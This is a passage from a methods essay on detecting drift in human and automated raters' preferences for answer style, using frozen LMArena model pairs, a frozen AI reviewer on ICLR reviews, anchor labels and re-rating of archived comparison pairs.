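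The ranking was also less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May 2023 level. Few people voted in those months, on a small set of early models, so the fall may not mean much. Voters may instead have become less careful, or some of the stronger models may have become worse. In any case, the evidence for stable relative verdicts covers less than eight months.

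Arena's voters also volunteered to compare chatbots. They probably encountered new models earlier than most people did, and paid annotators' preferences may have changed more slowly or in other ways.

### A test for taste

To measure taste, an analyst can ask whether the more heavily styled model in each frozen pair wins a growing share of decisive votes, and whether it gains more where the style gap is larger. In log-odds, the chance that the styled model wins is

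pair's baseline + c × strength gap × t + d × style gap × t

In this model, t is time, and each gap is the styled model's lead over its opponent. The baseline covers everything constant about the two models, including their difference in quality and how much voters liked the style at the start. The term with c allows for voting that becomes noisier or more consistent. The aim is to estimate d, the change in the style weight per unit of time.

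When two models with a typical style gap split their decisive votes evenly, a rise of 0.1 log-odds in the style weight moves the more styled model's share from 50% to σ(0.1), or about 52.5%. The table shows the effect of the same rise at other gaps, and in pairs where the more styled model already wins 70% of the time.

| Style gap | Styled model starts at 50% | Styled model starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
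| None | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Half the typical gap | 51.2% | 71.0% |
| Typical gap | 52.5% | 72.1% |
| Twice the typical gap | 55.0% | 74.0% |

The pattern across rows is more convincing than a single trend. If styled models gain just as much in pairs with almost no style gap, something other than style is causing the gain.

Such a change would also affect the leaderboard. To keep scores comparable over time, LMArena holds one frozen open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points in its charts of score changes, but voters' standards can still shift. After a rise of 0.1 in the style weight, every model that leads Mixtral by a typical style gap would gain about 17 points without having improved.

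Existing data would support a first version of the test. The log has the length of every answer, so length gaps can be calculated from it directly. Measuring formatting gaps requires the text of the answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) measured the stylistic distance between pairs of models by counting headings, list items, bold passages, emoji and several other features in about 106,000 released votes from June to August 2024. That distance shows how much two models differ but not which one is more styled, which can be determined from the same counts. LMSYS also released votes together with their style counts in August 2024.

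The release used for *Similar Models, Broken Odds* has no answers from models that left the site before June 2024. One such model is Claude 2.0, which last appeared in March 2024 and forms one of the fourteen long-observed pairs with gpt-4-0613. Researchers would have to find older answers from these models or generate new ones, which may no longer be possible for a closed model. They would also have to assume that each model's style was the same in 2023 as in mid-2024, and the unstable answer lengths give some reason to doubt this.

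If sampling error were the only source of error, detecting a move from 50% to 52.5% would take about 6,300 decisive votes in each period. The log has far more, but shocks that affect a whole week limit its precision. If the styled model's share can be estimated as precisely as the stronger model's share was, the 2024 votes would have an 80% chance of revealing a rise of about 0.11 over the seven months. That is a large change compared with Arena's published style weights, which hardly differed between 2024 and 2025, so a null result would rule out only fast drift.

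Several other changes could produce the same pattern as a change in taste:

- If people ask more questions that suit lists and headings, the styled model gains most where the gap is largest. The analyst should estimate d separately for each type of prompt.
- If the website starts to display formatting properly, the gain also grows with the gap, but it arrives in a single jump.
- If one model receives a new instruction about length, its own pairs move and others don't. Repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn will show this.
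- As rejections rise, the remaining decisive votes become a more selective group. The result should also hold among strong pairs, whose answers voters seldom reject.

Re-anchoring cannot remove these problems because it subtracts the same amount from every pair, while the effect of a change in taste on a pair depends on how much its two models differ in style. Using stored answers instead of live models would also keep the prompts constant.

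Researchers cannot follow the old pairs on the site indefinitely, because the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says a model may be retired when a newer version appears or when several companies offer something cheaper and better. Long-lived frozen pairs existed in 2023 and 2024 by accident, and site operators who want to measure drift would have to keep some on purpose. At the traffic of early August 2024, about 5,800 votes a day, reserving 2% of comparisons for a few frozen pairs with large style gaps would yield 6,300 decisive votes in roughly three months. Some visitors would get answers from outdated models as a result.

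## Using an unchanged automated rater as the reference

Most archives contain few frozen models, and the texts in them changed from year to year along with the people who judged them. Researchers can still use these archives if they add a rater that stays the same. They have one AI model score both old and new texts with the same prompt, then compare its style weights with those of the people who judged the texts at the time.

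### How the subtraction works

Suppose the human weight on bold text falls from 0.20 to 0.12 between two periods, while the frozen automated rater's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.11. The automated rater applied the same standard throughout, so its fall of 0.04 must come from the texts. Perhaps bold became common in weaker answers. That would have lowered the human weight too, so only the rest of the human change counts as drift:

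human change − machine change = −0.08 − (−0.04) = −0.04

If the automated rater's weight stays flat, the method attributes all of the change in the human raters' weight to the humans. The automated rater's judgments don't have to be good. A rater that overvalues length by the same amount every year still works as a reference, just as a clock that is always ten minutes fast still times a race correctly.

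The subtraction does rely on one demanding assumption, which is that a change in the texts would move both weights by the same amount.

### Eight years of peer reviews

In September 2026 Zheng applied this method to ICLR, which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The study covers 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025 and 124,615 human reviews. Its 81,850 machine reviews come from a dataset that Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gen-Review*. Between February and April 2025 they sent the papers to ChatPDF, an online service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o family of models.

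Zheng measured elaborate general vocabulary in each abstract by counting the syllables in non-technical words of three or more syllables and dividing by the abstract's length. The average rose slowly from 32.7 in 2018 to 36.3 in 2023, then jumped to 43.2 by 2025 as authors began to write with language models. For each year, Zheng used a regression to estimate how many standard deviations higher a paper scored when its vocabulary was one standard deviation more elaborate, holding constant technical jargon, variation in sentence length and abstract length.

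| Year | Human coefficient (standard error) | Machine coefficient (standard error) | Human − machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 (0.039) | +0.080 (0.039) | +0.062 |
| 2019 | +0.081 (0.030) | +0.077 (0.030) | +0.004 |
| 2020 | +0.018 (0.024) | +0.101 (0.024) | −0.083 |
| 2021 | +0.060 (0.022) | +0.060 (0.023) | 0.000 |
| 2022 | +0.080 (0.022) | +0.113 (0.023) | −0.033 |
| 2023 | +0.015 (0.018) | +0.071 (0.019) | −0.056 |
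| 2024 | +0.024 (0.012) | +0.063 (0.014) | −0.039 |
| 2025 | −0.015 (0.009) | +0.082 (0.011) | −0.097 |

The human coefficient fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the machine's barely moved, from +0.080 to +0.082. These endpoints exaggerate the change, because the 2018 figure rests on only 922 papers. When Zheng pooled 2018–2020 and compared it with 2023–2025, the human coefficient fell by 0.0485 and the machine's by 0.0076:

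−0.0485 − (−0.0076) = −0.0409

If the errors in the two figures are independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.087 to +0.005, which just includes zero. Zheng's main test uses all eight years and is more precise. In that test, the human trend is 0.0100 a year below the machine's, with a 90% interval of −0.0158 to −0.0042.

The effect was small throughout. In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored a paper at the 90th percentile for elaborate vocabulary 0.075 standard deviations higher than a paper at the median. By 2023–2025, that advantage had fallen to 0.002. In the machine's reviews, the advantage fell from 0.109 to 0.094.

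This is a shift away from a trait of AI prose. As submissions used more of the vocabulary that language models favour, human scores stopped rising with it. Variation in sentence length, which became slightly less common in submissions after 2023, kept its weight in human scores. But the weight of technical jargon fell by 0.0098 a year relative to the automated rater, about as fast as that of general vocabulary. Jargon mostly reflects a paper's topic, so some of the decline may have little to do with AI style.

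### The safeguards

Every coefficient might have been shrinking, for example because the pool of reviewers was growing. The forty random word lists are evidence against this, since their trends averaged −0.0005 and none came near −0.0100. Zheng also shuffled the year labels thirty times, and no shuffle produced a trend as large as the real one. With so few repetitions, each check can only put the probability of a chance result below about 3%.

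The dataset contained abstracts as they now appear on ICLR's site, which authors often revise after review. In a sample of 1,800 submissions, the share with a changed abstract rose from 12% in 2018 to 72% in 2021, and abstracts of accepted papers changed more often. Zheng therefore recovered the submitted versions for every year except 2024, for which the earliest available copy dates from after the discussion with reviewers. With the recovered text, the human decline grew from 0.0433 to 0.0485.

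Two of the seven findings that Zheng withdrew concern model style. An early analysis suggested that reviewers penalised words typical of language models, but three quarters of the words on its list were ordinary vocabulary. The distinctive ones became 625% more common and had no relation to scores. Another early result suggested that elaborate vocabulary had begun to lower scores. Its weight was zero once the regression controlled for other features, so reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding it without starting to penalise it.

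### Did the change follow ChatGPT?

Zheng interprets the decline as reviewers discounting elaborate prose once language models had made it easy to produce. The dates fit this poorly, because the human coefficient had already fallen to +0.018 in 2020, before recovering to +0.080 in 2022. Zheng notes that the trend is clear for 2022–2025 but not statistically significant for 2018–2021. However, the estimated slope for the earlier years, −0.0129, is slightly steeper than the slope for the whole period. It falls short of significance because ICLR received far fewer papers then, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the decline began later.

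Zheng also states that reviewers judged the ICLR 2023 papers after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but the conference's timetable contradicts this. According to ICLR's *Area Chair Guide*, which agrees with the official dates ICLR published, reviewers had from 12 to 24 October 2022, substitute reviewers had until 3 November, and authors received the reviews on 4 November. Reviewers could still change their scores during the discussion, which ran until 12 December, but they had made their initial judgments almost four weeks before anyone could use ChatGPT. The drop from +0.080 in 2022 to +0.015 in 2023 therefore can't be mainly a reaction to ChatGPT.

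Moving ICLR 2023 to the correct side of the date doesn't remove the overall effect. Weighting each year by its precision gives these averages:

| | Reviewed before ChatGPT (2018–2023) | Reviewed after (2024–2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.051 | −0.001 | −0.052 |
| Machine | +0.083 | +0.075 | −0.009 |

The human coefficient fell by 0.044 relative to the machine's from before ChatGPT to after it (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.08). But a slow decline that began earlier would produce the same result, and the coefficient didn't fall between 2023 and 2024, when a reaction to ChatGPT should first have appeared.

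### Could the papers have changed instead?

The most serious rival explanation is that elaborate prose stopped being a sign of good research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints from three large archives. Manuscripts with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

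Their measure of complexity, unlike Zheng's, includes sentence length, and their method of detecting AI help is imperfect. But if complex writing remained associated with higher scores in unassisted papers, a growing share of AI-assisted papers could have moved the overall coefficient toward zero without any change in how reviewers judged content.

A frozen rater corrects for this only if its scores respond to content as strongly as human scores do. Suppose the correlation between elaborate vocabulary and a paper's real quality falls from 0.10 to zero. For each standard deviation of quality, human scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations and machine scores by 0.1. Then

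human change = 0.5 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.05

machine change = 0.1 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.01

The difference is −0.04, almost exactly Zheng's estimate, even though no reviewer has changed. Zheng requires only that changes in the papers push both coefficients in the same direction. This example meets that condition and still produces false drift. The random word lists can't detect the problem either, because it arises when words lose their link with quality, and random words never had one.

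The machine scores may not have been sensitive enough. Zheng says the machine reviews came from one prompt, but Demetrio and colleagues used three for each paper: a neutral one, one asking for a positive review and one asking for a negative review. Every paper got all three, so the mix was the same each year and the rater was still unchanged. But the positive prompt ruled out scores below 6 and the negative prompt ruled out scores above 5, so the instructions largely determined two thirds of the ratings. Even with the neutral prompt, all but 35 of roughly 27,000 reviews with a readable score recommended acceptance, and the most common score was 8 out of 10.

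On the other hand, Zheng found a correlation of 0.245 between machine and human scores. That is not bad for peer review, since *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that among ICLR 2027 submissions, one reviewer's rating correlates with the average of two others at only 0.20. The machine scores evidently reflect some of what reviewers value, but they may not distinguish a strong paper from a weak one with polished prose.

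Zheng's study is therefore good evidence that elaborate vocabulary stopped being associated with human scores, but weaker evidence that reviewers' standards changed. A change in the reviewers would be much more plausible if the analysis were repeated on papers without signs of AI help and the coefficient for human scores fell for those papers too.

### What the machine had read

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, according to *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), so the model may have been trained on many of the older papers together with their reviews and decisions. If it memorized those outcomes, its scores would partly repeat the human standards of the time for older papers but not for newer ones, and its coefficient could stay flat by coincidence.

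Recent models do remember such papers. Given only titles, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 decided ICLR 2026 papers and made no mistakes. Guo also found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. GPT-4o recommended accepting nearly every paper, which suggests that it recalled few rejections, but this evidence is indirect. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise sound research ideas, reduces the problem by separately analysing papers newer than the models' training data. A drift study also needs old texts, so it should use a model whose training ended before the earliest of them.

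Human reviewers read the submitted paper, while the machine read the latest PDF, which authors had often improved in response to the reviews. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) identifies the same mismatch in other comparisons of human and machine reviews. Zheng argues that it affects the level of the machine's coefficient but not its trend. But authors didn't revise equally often every year, so the mismatch may also affect the trend.

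Another mismatch is that Zheng measured vocabulary in abstracts, while the machine read whole papers, as reviewers are supposed to. If authors now polish abstracts more than the rest, abstracts are a weaker guide to the whole paper, and both coefficients should shrink. The machine's coefficient hardly shrank, so this is probably not the main cause.

Some reviewers use AI. Another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, barred one group of its reviewers from using it. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that 22.5% of the survey respondents from that group said they had used it anyway. If such tools favor the same style as the frozen rater, reviewers' use of them would have moved the human coefficient toward the machine's and hidden part of the decline.

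### When the automated rater changes

The method fails if the automated rater changes during the study, and a new version can give very different verdicts. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, review the same 183 ICLR submissions. The share of submissions on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with the newer version. When both versions were told that about 30% of papers are accepted, the gap on a smaller sample was still 79 points. The rankings changed less, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 when the same version ranked a set of papers twice.

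Models also differ in how much weight they give to style. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added meaningless padding to answers to test whether it swayed automated judges. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. If a researcher switched from the Qwen model to a MiniMax model halfway through a study, the preference for longer answers would appear to drop sharply.

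Training can create such differences. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) took two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the models from successive stages of training each judge 200 pairs of short stories. The table shows how much doubling a story's length changed its chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Question and model family | Before this training | After |
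|---|---|---|
| More creative, OLMo-2 | +0.3 | +7.5 |
| More creative, Zephyr | +8.4 | +14.0 |
| Better, OLMo-2 | −4.8 | −11.0 |
| Better, Zephyr | +4.9 | +12.1 |

Length mattered more after training in every row, but whether the judges favored longer or shorter text depended on the family and the question. The results for "better" are more trustworthy than those for creativity, because the trained judges asked about creativity no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. The preference for predictable prose, which the researchers had expected training to create, grew by less than one point. With only ten writing prompts, however, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs.

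### Human labels as the fixed point

A reverse method can detect changes in an automated judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) considers a company that uses an AI model to score its product and sees the scores fall, either because the product got worse or because the judge changed. To find out which, the company stores some answers with fixed human labels, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge rescore one. Changes in the product can't affect stored answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

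Li tracks the gap with a running total that works like a bettor's wealth. It starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by

1 + stake × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If it is usually 0.50 and drops to 0.46, a stake of 1 multiplies the total by 1.04 with each anchor score. A second total tracks moves in the other direction. With two totals for each of five rating criteria and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.05 = 200, which the growing total passes after 136 anchor scores. While the judge stays the same, the total doesn't grow on average, so the company can check it as often as it likes. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every score gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

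When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li switched to a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

In a study of rater drift, anchor items with fixed human labels can confirm that the automated rater hasn't changed, but they can't reveal drift in people because no new human labels are collected. If a company keeps renewing its labels, a growing gap between human and automated ratings could come from a change in either, and *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends investigating the human raters and the automated rater together. A study should therefore keep at least one set of labels that nobody renews.

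### When an automated reference is usable

The safest automated rater for comparing pairs of AI answers is an open-weight model that researchers store themselves. It should judge every pair in both orders, using the same prompt, and do all the judging in one short period with early and late pairs mixed. A model trained before 2023 can't have seen the answers or the votes. It will be a weak judge by current standards, but that matters only if it misses differences in quality that people notice.

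Pairs in which one answer has a known flaw can test whether the frozen rater responds to quality as strongly as people do. If people choose the correct answer 80% of the time and the frozen rater chooses it 60% of the time, the rater's response to quality is about 0.3 times the human one in log-odds. Subtracting its trend would then remove only about 30% of any false drift caused by improving answers. Researchers could scale up the rater's trend to compensate, but that would also scale up its error. It would be better to use a more sensitive rater and to repeat the analysis with frozen models from several developers. If the estimated drift depends on which model's trend they subtract, it probably reflects what the models fail to detect more than a change in people.

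Even an accurate automated rater is unsuitable if its developer keeps retraining it on new human ratings. Its preferences would drift along with those of the human raters, so the subtraction would cancel the drift that the study is meant to measure.

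## Having archived comparison pairs rated again

Researchers can remove the effect of changes in the answers by asking people to judge the same stored answers again. Subtracting a frozen automated rater's trend corrects for those changes only roughly. Some archives hold comparison pairs and verdicts from before ChatGPT's release. If today's raters pick the more styled answer in those pairs more often than the original raters did, the cause must be a change in taste, a different kind of rater or different judging conditions.

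### Trend scoring in school tests

Testing agencies already use this method, which testing specialists call trend scoring. When a school test reuses a question in a later year, a new team marks the later pupils' written answers, so higher marks could mean better answers or more lenient markers. The agency therefore has the new team mark some of the earlier answers too, and compares those marks with the original ones.

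*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how each country's markers rescore 200 old answers per question in TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Everyone who marks those questions has to take part, and the old answers appear during ordinary marking. The new marks usually match the old ones. In the 2019 round, they matched 97% of the time on average for fourth-graders' mathematics answers. For PIRLS (2023), a related reading test, agreement was 90% in Azerbaijan and 97% in Finland.

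In 2020, markers rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). For three questions, with 1,000 answers each, they gave the original mark 77%, 93% and 83% of the time, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

NCES expects agreement across years to be close to the agreement between markers in the earlier year. For a rough comparison, NCES's *Number of Items, Reading Long-Term Trend Assessment, by Interrater Agreement Range* reports how often markers working in the same year, 2020, agreed with each other. They agreed 70–79% of the time on three of nine reading questions, 80–89% on four and at least 90% on two. The eight-year gap therefore seems to have added little disagreement.

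The agreement rate alone can miss drift, because when new marks differ from old ones on 20% of answers, the differences may go in both directions or all in one. NAEP's scoring system therefore also divides the average difference between new and old marks by its standard error. If the result falls outside −1.5 to 1.5, marking stops until supervisors have worked out a remedy, usually discussing answers with the markers or retraining them, as NCES's *t statistics* explains.

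The parallel with AI ratings fails here because an agency wants its markers to apply the old standard. It gives them a scoring guide and corrects them when they stray from it. NAEP even uses old answers to qualify markers during training. A drift study has to measure raters' preferences without correcting them. The school results show that trained markers can hold a standard for eight years, but they are poor evidence that untrained raters' preferences stay the same.

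Changes in markers can also affect results without making marking consistently stricter or more lenient. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* compared two years of reading and writing tests and found no consistent shift in either direction across grades and subjects. Adjusting for changes in the markers still altered the writing results enough to change pupils' proficiency classifications.

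### Choosing an archive

A usable archive includes the text of both answers, the verdict, the instructions and, ideally, a code for each rater. Three public collections are old enough. OpenAI released comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. For OpenAI's WebGPT project in 2021, people compared longer answers that a model had written using web searches. Anthropic published comparisons between chatbot replies in 2022, collected in separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness. All three include the texts and verdicts, and each has more pairs than a re-rating study needs.

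| Archive | Instructions to raters | Rater codes | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Detailed, in the paper | Yes | The post contains everything a rater has to check | Very short texts |
| WebGPT | Criteria described in the paper | No | Full-length answers | Facts may be out of date |
| Anthropic replies | Largely left to raters' own judgment | No | Closest to today's chatbots | No way to tell who judged what |

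The summaries are probably the best place to start. Their rater codes let an analyst check whether a few people made most of the judgments. If so, those people's personal habits are part of the old standard, and adding new raters can't average them out. However, OpenAI's researchers trained and checked the original raters closely, so people recruited online today would differ from them in training and supervision as well as in when they rated the summaries.

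The answers in all three have little of modern models' style. They are mostly plain text, with hardly any bold, headings or emoji. Re-rating them can test whether raters now give different weight to length, lists and vocabulary, but not to formatting that spread later. Adding that formatting to the old answers, as in pairs with matched content, doesn't help, because there are no original ratings of the formatted versions to compare with.

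Old rating instructions are often harder to find than old answers. The organisers of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology, reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered had enough information and few enough obstacles for the evaluation to be repeated. NAEP avoids this problem by updating its notes after each round, so that later trainers know how earlier ones settled doubtful cases. Companies that collect preference ratings could do the same at little cost.

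### The verdicts nobody can collect

Old and new raters could each judge old and new answers, which makes four combinations. For example, styled answers might have won 50% of their comparisons in the archive, while today's raters might pick them 54% of the time in the same pairs and 62% in current pairs.

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 50% | Cannot be known |
| New raters | 54% | 62% |

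The 4-point difference in the first column comes from the raters or the judging conditions, while the 8-point difference in the bottom row comes from the answers, as today's raters see them. We can't conclude from this that raters account for a third of the 12-point rise in ordinary ratings.

If raters in 2021 would have split evenly on today's answers, a change in raters' taste accounts for all 12 points on those answers. If they would have picked the styled answers 62% of the time, raters' taste for the new answers hasn't changed. The other three numbers fit either case. The people who could have rated these answers in 2021 have since spent years reading AI text, so nobody can now collect the missing ratings.

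A re-rating study can therefore show whether raters now judge old answers differently, but not how much of the rise in live ratings would have occurred under the old standard. It also can't show whether raters have developed a taste for features that barely existed in the archive. A reward model trained only on old verdicts could be used to estimate the rise under the old standard, but the estimate would deserve little weight because the training data would contain few or no headings or emoji.

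Storing today's pairs, verdicts and instructions would give researchers in 2030 an archive with plenty of modern formatting, but they would still have no verdicts from 2026 raters on answers written in 2030.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Some new verdicts will differ from the old ones even if raters' preferences haven't drifted, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared stored pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

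Taste is unlikely to drift much in three days, so nearly all the reversals must be noise. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 79% if the comparisons are independent. The pairs were also unusual, because one answer in each drew on personal information about the rater and the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Ordinary pairs with more similar answers might produce more reversals.

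An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with fairly clear preferences. Suppose a rater leans toward one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the chance of the same verdict twice is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Longer gaps between ratings are harder to interpret because real change can mix with noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored a set of AI images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was moderate, at 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were a single step on the rating scale. One person's scores can't show what happens to raters in general.

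Single cases can look much worse. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a public dataset of scores for chatbot answers, and found 44 cases where one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores that differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected only cases with a difference of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how common such gaps are.

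Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. Pairs like these are worth leaving out because they add reversals and almost no information about taste.

More raters per pair would also reduce the noise. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings need three or four raters per item to reach moderate reliability. Researchers can add raters for the new ratings but not for the original ones. Archives also rarely show how consistent the original raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used feedback datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

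### Sampling by style gap, not by winner

Because raters reverse their choices this often, a poor selection of pairs can make preferences appear to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose a researcher has raters judge 1,000 pairs again, all of which the plain answer originally won. If raters repeat their choices 68% of the time, they will now pick the styled answer in about 320 pairs, even if nobody's taste has changed. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because some of the plain answers originally won by chance. Selecting only pairs that the styled answer won would produce a false shift toward the plain answer.

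Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which scorers re-mark 100 exam papers, giving each a 1 or a 2 with equal probability regardless of its original mark. If 50 papers originally got a 1 and 50 got a 2, the old and new averages agree. If 90 papers originally got the same mark, the averages differ by 0.4, an overwhelming difference on a standard test (t = 6.83). If 80 papers originally got the other mark, the averages differ by 0.3 in the opposite direction. The same scorers look unchanged, stricter or more lenient depending only on which papers the agency picked for rescoring.

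A re-rating study should group pairs by how much the two answers differ in style, then sample at random within each group, regardless of which answer won. If raters' preferences haven't changed, they will reverse about as many verdicts toward the more styled answer as away from it, even if that answer won in 60% of the archived pairs.

Counting features sorts the pairs better than using an embedding, a numerical summary of a text that mostly reflects its meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form. These ratings correlated most strongly with similarity in the use of lists (0.59), followed by length (0.41) and headings (0.39). The correlation with embedding similarity was only 0.14, so pairs that look very different to a reader can have nearly identical embeddings.

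A random sample is sometimes impossible, for instance when a company kept only the pairs that one side won. Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by using second scores from the original period. For example, among pairs in which one original rater picked the plain answer, a second original rater might have picked the styled answer 30% of the time. If new raters pick it 35% of the time, raters have moved 5 points toward style. The selection affects both percentages equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

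Without second scores, an analyst can reweight the sample to match the whole archive. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) reports that reweighting gives the right result on average but may invalidate the usual significance tests. Reweighting also can't recover a kind of pair that is missing from the sample altogether.

### Restoring the original task

New raters should read the original instructions, choose among the original answer options and see the texts as the original raters saw them. If a tie button were added, for example, new raters would mark ties on some close pairs that the original raters decided by style.

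How an answer appears on the screen can matter a great deal. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a cost-saving measure on Compar:IA to study this. From March 2026, when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either had the model write a fresh answer, shown as it was produced, or replayed a stored one. A replay typically took 0.3 seconds to appear, while a fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

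Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. The texts won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also more likely to call them superficial or incorrect when they appeared all at once. This comparison was not fully randomised, but the random draw gave a similar result. Within the same prompt, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Many of the prompts were short and repetitive, such as questions about the capital of France, so the effect may differ on other tasks.

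A gap of that size would hide any plausible drift, but it arises when one answer streams and the other doesn't. When both answers were replays, the left one won 49% of the time, so neither side had an advantage. A re-rating study can avoid the problem by showing both answers complete from the start, for both archived and current pairs.

Delivering both answers the same way doesn't remove every effect of delivery. In Chen and colleagues' data, the penalty for appearing all at once was 19 points among short answers and 48 among long ones, although the relationship with length is uncertain. Showing every answer all at once might therefore change how much length affects preferences. Replayed answers also received fewer thumbs-up than streamed ones, even when the rival answer was a replay too, so delivery may also affect absolute ratings. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that people who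 listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them.

Raters shouldn't know which pairs are old or what the study is testing. Researchers can remove dates and model names and mix the archived pairs with current ones, which also lets them collect current raters' judgments of current answers. Because the original raters couldn't consult a chatbot, researchers should ask the new raters not to use one and check for signs that any of them did.

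Mixing archived pairs with current ones can distort the ratings, because the old answers may look weak by comparison. Raters who find both answers in a pair poor may stop weighing the content and choose by appearance, which would look like a growing taste for style. A re-rating study could test for this by adapting the design of *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), in which listeners rated the same synthetic voices several times, each time among a smaller and better set of competitors. Some raters, chosen at random, could see one current pair in ten, and the others five in ten. If both groups shift equally on the archived pairs, the current pairs mixed in are probably not the cause.

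Some archived answers have also gone out of date, such as a 2021 answer that names the British prime minister. Longer answers tend to contain more claims that can go out of date, so new raters may mark them down for errors that didn't exist when the original raters judged them, and the weight raters give to length would appear to fall. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without prompts about time or current events. A study that spans five years should also exclude prompts about things that change more slowly, including prices, software and medical advice. Summaries avoid most of the problem, because raters check them against a post that hasn't changed.

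### Counting the reversals

Suppose new raters judge 1,000 archived pairs, each containing a more styled and a plainer answer. They agree with the old verdict on 690 pairs. Of the other 310, 170 verdicts move toward the styled answer and 140 move away from it. The styled answers' win rate has risen by

(170 − 140) / 1,000 = 3 points

The 310 reversals are not evidence of drift. Raters with a test-retest agreement of 68% would produce about 320 without any change in taste. Only the imbalance between the two directions is informative. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, compares that imbalance with what chance would produce:

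z = (170 − 140) / √(170 + 140) ≈ 1.7

This result is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value of at least 1.96. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.4 to +6.4 points, which is compatible with no drift and also with a change three times as large as the 2 points that could matter in training. The table shows how many pairs a study would need for an 80% chance of achieving different goals.

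| Goal | Share of verdicts that reverse | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point shift | 31% | 2,700 |
| Detect a 3-point shift | 40% | 3,500 |
| Detect a 2-point shift | 31% | 6,100 |
| Show that any shift is within ±2 points, if there is none | 31% | 8,100 |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because the old and new verdicts come from different people, who usually agree less with each other than one person does with themselves. Pairing still requires fewer votes than using two separate sets, which would need 9,800 votes per period to detect a 2-point shift.

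These figures assume independent verdicts. If 30 people judge 90 pairs each, one rater's preference for lists can affect 90 verdicts, so it is better to have many raters judge a few pairs each.

Careless rating can also shift the results. If styled answers won 60% of the archived pairs and the new raters judge with 25% more noise, the win rate falls to about 58%, which looks like movement away from style. Including some pairs in which one answer is plainly worse will reveal the problem, because careless raters will also pick the better answer in those pairs less often than the original raters did.

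As with frozen models, a shift is more convincing if it grows with the style gap.

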